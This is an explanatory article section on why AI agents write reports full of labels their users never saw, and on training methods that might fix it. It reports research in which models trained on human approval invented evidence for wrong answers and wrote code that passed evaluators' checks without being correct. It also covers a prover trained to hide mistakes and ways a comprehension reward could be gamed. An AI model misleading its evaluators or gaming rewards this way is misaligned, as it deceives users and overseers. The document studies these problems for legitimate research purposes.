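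Users can supply the missing information. Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5 what larger task a request belongs to, who the result is for and what they need it for. The shop owner could have written, "I run the shop and I don't program. I need one customer list for a newsletter on Friday, and orders are still coming in." The agent would then have known how technical to make its report and that the old lists were still changing.

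Instructions also go out of date. According to Anthropic's overview of its prompting advice, the Fable 5.2 guide covers prompts and harnesses designed for earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* tells developers not to carry over every old instruction, because this can add noise or make answers mechanical. A rule against arrow chains, for example, may be unnecessary once a model has stopped writing them. But developers still need to tell the model how its output is displayed, because even a much better model can't work out from its context that a product hides its tool output.

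## How training produces the habit and how it can reduce it

Developers have to send an instruction with every request, and the model may return to its default anyway, as Mythos Preview did. Training can change the default. Developers train most assistants partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training software makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the reward doesn't depend on whether a reader could follow the final message, this process doesn't reinforce explaining "option B".

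That is one of five possible explanations for the habit. Several could be true at once, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Rewards for finishing the task

Automatic checks of an agent's work usually ignore its final message, and an experiment with maths problems suggests that training on such checks can make the writing worse. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, with several approaches to each question. Late in training the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

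In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a model's solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a highly trained model as on those from a model with less training.

The contractors could see the whole problem, so missing information did not make the solutions hard to follow. The experiment shows that rewarding correctness can make writing worse, but not that it leads to references to things the reader hasn't seen. To test whether it does, a company could save copies of a model at intervals while training it on agent tasks, and have each copy write a report on the same finished session. If the number of these references stayed level while task scores rose, this explanation would be wrong.

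### Graders who have read the transcript

A grader who has read the transcript understands "Went with option B" and has no reason to mark it down, and an instruction to judge as an outsider may not help. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) needed a model to judge trivia answers only by how confident they sounded. They told it to ignore its own knowledge, but it had difficulty doing so, especially when the same model had written the answers, so they had to delete the answer from each response before the model judged it.

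This evidence is indirect, because it shows that such graders are unreliable but not how training with them affects an agent. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the same grading instructions. One copy's grader would read the whole transcript, and the other's would read only the user's request and the final message. If both copies referred equally often to things the user had not seen, the grader's access to the transcript would not be the cause.

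A grader without the transcript can't tell whether a report is true, so a developer would probably need one grader with the transcript to check the facts and another without it to check clarity.

### Pressure to be brief

A developer can discourage long replies by subtracting a little from the reward for every token. The penalty is the same for every token, so an agent can reduce it either by leaving out a detail the reader doesn't need or by replacing "the program now waits for the save to finish" with "option B". If a grader also checks that the report covers every step, using the label is safer for the agent, because the report still mentions the step.

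Pressure to be brief can't be the only cause, because the maths solutions became unintelligible while they were getting longer, and users of Opus 5 complained about undefined terms in very long replies. Such pressure can also be harmless. Under CollabLLM, a training method that penalises length, conversations became shorter and people rated them more highly.

A developer could test this explanation by training copies of a model with penalties of different strengths. If the explanation is right, the copies with stronger penalties should pack the same facts into fewer words and refer more often to things the user hasn't seen. The explanation is wrong if those copies instead drop the less important facts and explain the rest properly.

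### Shorthand from hidden reasoning

A model's reasoning doesn't have to be clear to other readers, so it can become as terse as a person's private notes. The model may then use the same labels and style in its messages. The system card in which Anthropic (2026) remarks on Mythos 5's denser reasoning also covers Fable 5. The two models have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and differ only in their safeguards, so the remark presumably applies to both.

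The card's summary doesn't link Fable 5's dense reasoning to the shorthand in its messages. One could cause the other, or both could result from the same rewards for finishing tasks. Mythos Preview also wrote messages that assumed too much, although its reasoning was less dense, so the fault can occur without unusually dense reasoning.

A researcher could test the connection by stopping a model just before its final message and rewriting its reasoning in plain language, with the same facts but no invented labels. If the new message still contained as many references to things the user hadn't seen, the wording of the reasoning would not be the cause. Outsiders can't run this test on Claude because they don't have its raw reasoning, but they could run it on an open-weight model.

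### Conversations written by one model

Some training data consists of conversations that a model wrote. If one model writes both sides, it has access to everything either speaker knows. A model trained on these conversations might learn to write as if the other person already had the relevant facts.

*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of simulating a conversation, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The simulations drew on 90 social scenarios and 40 characters, and each character had private information and a private goal. In the first version, a single model had all the information and wrote the whole conversation. In the second, two models each played one character and had only that character's information. In the third, two models each played one character but also had the other character's private information. GPT-4 then scored how well the characters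 achieved their goals.

Scores were significantly higher in the two versions with shared information. In one scenario, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. The single writer could see both lists of friends, and it named the mutual friend 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for models with separate information. People also found the single writer's conversations more natural, so a developer who selected training data for quality might well choose them.

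Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 further on 1,252 conversations in which a single writer wrote both sides, and tested it in conversations where each speaker had separate information. It sounded more natural but barely improved at finding mutual friends. In one example, it asked "do you know Chris?" and then tried another name, a strategy that works right away only for a writer who can see both lists of friends. It did improve at bargaining, but probably by becoming too agreeable. It reached a deal in 93% of sales, up from 30% and close to the single writer's 94%.

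A model can pick up habits from an all-knowing writer that don't work when the model knows less. The same data may also cause the model to refer to things its user hasn't seen. To test this, researchers could train a second copy of the model on conversations between models with separate information, then compare the two copies' reports on the same agent sessions. If both copies made such references equally often, this explanation would fail.

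Zhang's role-playing experiments suggest that making a small model larger doesn't solve the problem. In the Qwen3.5 family, the leak of speech in a language the character didn't know rose from 14 percentage points in a model with 0.8 billion weights to 83 points in one with 9 billion. The leak stopped when the model received only what its character could observe, and the character could still pass on what it was allowed to. Developers could write training conversations this way. A working agent can't use this fix, because it needs the tool outputs its user hasn't seen.

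### Prover-verifier training

Kirchner and colleagues, who did their work at OpenAI, also tried to repair the damage they had found. They trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. The verifier gives each solution z to a problem x a score v(x, z), which in the ideal case is either 0 or 1. Two conditions define that ideal:

- Completeness: the prover's solution is always correct, and v(x, z) = 1.
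- Soundness: v(x, z) = 0 for every wrong solution that a model of the prover's type could write.

Real models only come close to this. The training repeats three steps:

1. The verifier practises on a mixture of correct and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. It learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover works on a separate set of problems, in a role assigned at random. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the misleading role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
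3. The new solutions join the verifier's practice material. Both models go back to their starting weights, and the next round begins.

In the version that worked best, the prover wrote a batch of solutions to each problem, and the software subtracted the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average got a reward of −1. A solution above the average got the difference as its reward if it suited the prover's role, and the negative of that difference if it didn't.

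For example, suppose four solutions score 5, 3, 1 and −1. (In practice, scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.) The average is 2, so the differences from the average are 3, 1, −1 and −3. If the top solution is correct and the second is wrong, a helpful prover gets rewards of 3, −1, −1 and −1, while a misleading prover would get −3, 1, −1 and −1.

The misleading role makes empty persuasion less useful. If a confident tone gets a wrong solution past the verifier, the next verifier trains on that solution and learns not to rely on tone. The helpful prover then needs something that is hard to imitate in a wrong solution, such as steps the verifier can follow.

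The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before the training, and many more of them were correct. But the model gained only half as much accuracy as it did when rewarded for correctness alone, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% for the correctness reward alone.

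In a pilot study with design flaws, the contractors also got worse at spotting errors in the misleading prover's solutions. The training therefore also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes.

The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, though different settings might have changed that. A reader as capable as the writer may accept text that people can't use.

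The experiment used easy problems and models that are now old. Its verifier had the information it needed but lacked ability, like the shop owner who doesn't know what a race condition is, whereas the programmer who never saw the list with option B lacked information.

### Separating the work from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a clear explanation. They were wary of training the reasoning itself to be readable, since this might make the model less capable or teach it to hide its intentions.

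Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained Llama-2-7B, the solver, on maths problems, rewarding only correct answers, and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. The translator lost reward whenever its answer differed from the solver's.

The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9%. A single prover, trained with a method similar to OpenAI's, got 22.3%. That comparison may exaggerate the advantage, because the single prover couldn't reason before writing its solution. The translator's solutions generally became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people.

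For a model with dense reasoning, such as Fable 5, this arrangement would train only the message and leave the reasoning alone. But if the translator only has to preserve the final answer, it may lose everything else. In the shop example, it could pass on "It's safe to delete the old lists" and drop the assumption that nobody had placed a new order.

### Training with a simulated listener

LACIE trains a model to account for how its words will affect a listener. Mistral-7B generated ten answers to each of 10,000 questions. A second instance of the model played a listener who didn't know the answer and had to accept or reject each response.

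Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ranked the outcomes. The best were a correct answer the listener accepted and a wrong answer the listener rejected, followed by a correct answer the listener rejected. The worst was a wrong answer the listener accepted. They then trained the model on about 14,000 pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely.

Five people later judged answers to 100 questions, skipping any questions they could answer themselves. They accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained model, compared with 32 from the original, and almost the same number of correct ones (30 compared with 31). In a larger automatic test, the trained model declined to answer 25% of the questions, up from less than 1%. Its confident answers also became ruder. For example, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as the explanation for one answer.

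An agent trained like this might write, "I think it's safe to delete the old lists, but I haven't checked for new orders." That would have saved the shop owner. But the agent could still write "option B", because LACIE's listener judges only whether to believe an answer, not what its words refer to.

### Training with simulated users

A simulated user can ask what "option B" means. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used this possibility to reward each reply for what happened after it. GPT-4o-mini played a user with a goal, such as producing a particular article, and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reward for a whole conversation t with goal g was roughly:

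R(t, g) = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judge's rating

Here λ is the penalty for each token, and the judge is a model that rates qualities such as engagement from 0 to 1. The reward for the reply was the average over several simulated continuations.

A length penalty on single messages favours the original 18-word message about option B over the clear 85-word version, but a penalty on the whole conversation can reverse this. If the user has to ask "What is option B, and is the problem gone?" and then gets the 85-word explanation, the exchange takes 112 words. Sending the clear version first would have taken 85.

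CollabLLM improved Llama-3.1-8B modestly. In simulated conversations, one version of the trained model solved 13.0% of coding tasks and 16.5% of maths problems, compared with 11.0% and 12.5% for the original model with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%.

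Training also made the model ask more questions, some of them unnecessary. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. Some participants said it asked for information they had already given.

An assistant that does well with a simulated user won't necessarily do well with people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, but with different simulated users. When the simulator was a model told to act like a user, the assistant's reward rose during training, but 283 participants liked it no better than the untrained version, preferring it in 51% of comparisons. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, the assistant won 58% of comparisons.

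A larger simulator helped when it was based on real messages but not when it was role-playing. This seems to conflict with CollabLLM's success with a role-playing user, but the assistants, tasks and rewards differed, and CollabLLM's reward included a direct measure of whether the user had reached the goal.

*ZenGen* (2026) trains a model's reasoning about other people more directly. It identifies the social abilities in which a model is weak, builds training examples for them, and trains the model in stages. The model first imitates good answers, then learns from a teacher model's guidance on its own attempts, and finally practises with rewards based on written criteria. The benchmark can diagnose failures such as "knowledge-boundary leakage", which is close to the curse of knowledge and occurs when a model uses information that a character doesn't have.

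A version with 27 billion weights had the highest average score on five tests of social reasoning among the models compared. The developers also built a harness that, among other things, represents people's mental states while the model works. It raised scores for 14 of 15 combinations of model and test. This makes it more plausible that a record of what the user has seen would help an agent, but a model can answer questions about other minds well and still fail to use that ability well, as GPT-5 did.

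### What training on approval can do

A simpler approach would be to reward reports that people approve of, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found a serious problem with this. (In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, one model usually learns to predict people's ratings, and its predictions are used as the reward for training another.) The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

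Evaluators approved more of the work produced after training, but it was hardly more often correct. When the reward came from a model of people's judgments of similar answers, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers about the passages, up from 41.0% before training. Their acceptance rate for wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The reward for programs was based on the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for human approval, because the evaluators tended to try only a few simple tests themselves.

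The question-answering model learned to select or invent evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. Nobody instructed either model to mislead. LACIE also trains a model on a listener's reaction, but it checks each answer against the truth and treats a convincing wrong answer as the worst outcome.

### Rewarding a fresh reader's understanding

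These methods suggest how to turn the comprehension test into a reward. One model would write the questions from the transcript and mark the answers, and another would be the fresh reader, with "the message doesn't say" as an option. The reward could then be:

R = T + F − 0.5E − 0.001L

T is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. F is the share of questions the fresh reader answers correctly, and E is the share it gets wrong instead of choosing "the message doesn't say". L is the message's length in words. The table gives invented results for three messages about the same successful repair.

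| Message | Words | Correct (F) | Wrong (E) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, with option B | 18 | 35% | 15% | 1.26 |
| The rewritten version | 85 | 85% | 5% | 1.74 |
| A padded version | 1,200 | 90% | 5% | 0.68 |

The rewritten version scores highest, but only if the length penalty is about right. With no penalty, the padded version would beat it by 1.88 to 1.83. With a penalty ten times as large, the original would beat it by 1.10 to 0.98, and training would encourage the habit.

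An agent could also earn the reward by oversimplifying. If the questions cover only the main points, it can leave out a warning that the repair might slow down logins and still earn the full reward. It might even choose a worse repair because that one is easier to explain. The questions therefore need to cover risks and assumptions as well as results, and even then they may miss whatever the agent overlooked.

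The hardest problem to notice would be an agent learning to write for the simulated reader rather than for people. It may learn phrases that a particular reader model interprets correctly but that would baffle the shop owner. The poor results with an equally large verifier suggest using a weaker reader. Suh and colleagues' work suggests also testing the agent with a reader model that wasn't used in training. In their experiment, assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse with the simulator based on real messages. If an agent's reports improve for one reader model but not for others, it has learned to write for that model. Regular tests with people would still be necessary, since all the reader models might correctly interpret jargon that confuses people.

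### Short problems and long sessions

The experiments above used much shorter tasks than an agent's hour of work.

| Training method | Material | Length of each exchange | People in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier training | Grade-school maths | One solution | Contractors with 45 seconds per solution |
| Solver and translator | Grade-school maths | One solution | None |
| LACIE | Trivia | One answer | 5 |
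| Reward for approval (Wen and colleagues) | Reading questions and programs | One answer or program | 45 |
| CollabLLM | Documents, code and maths | A chat, with at least eight turns in the human study | 201 |
| Simulators compared by Suh and colleagues | Everyday requests to a chatbot | At most five exchanges in training | 283 |

*ZenGen* reports gains on tests of social reasoning, not on agents' summaries of their work. None of these experiments trained an agent that ran hundreds of commands and then had to explain the result to someone who had been away. Fable 5.1 uses less unexplained jargon than Fable 5, so a company can change the style of a model that works for hours, but the comparison doesn't show which training change was responsible.

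Repeating long sessions takes a lot of compute, but developers may be able to train the final message without doing so. A developer could save one finished session, have the agent write 16 different final messages for it, and reward those best understood by a reader who hasn't seen the session. Kim and Lee's translator learned in a similar way, from solutions that the solver had already written. This method wouldn't train code comments, briefs to subagents or notes between tool calls, each of which has a different reader.
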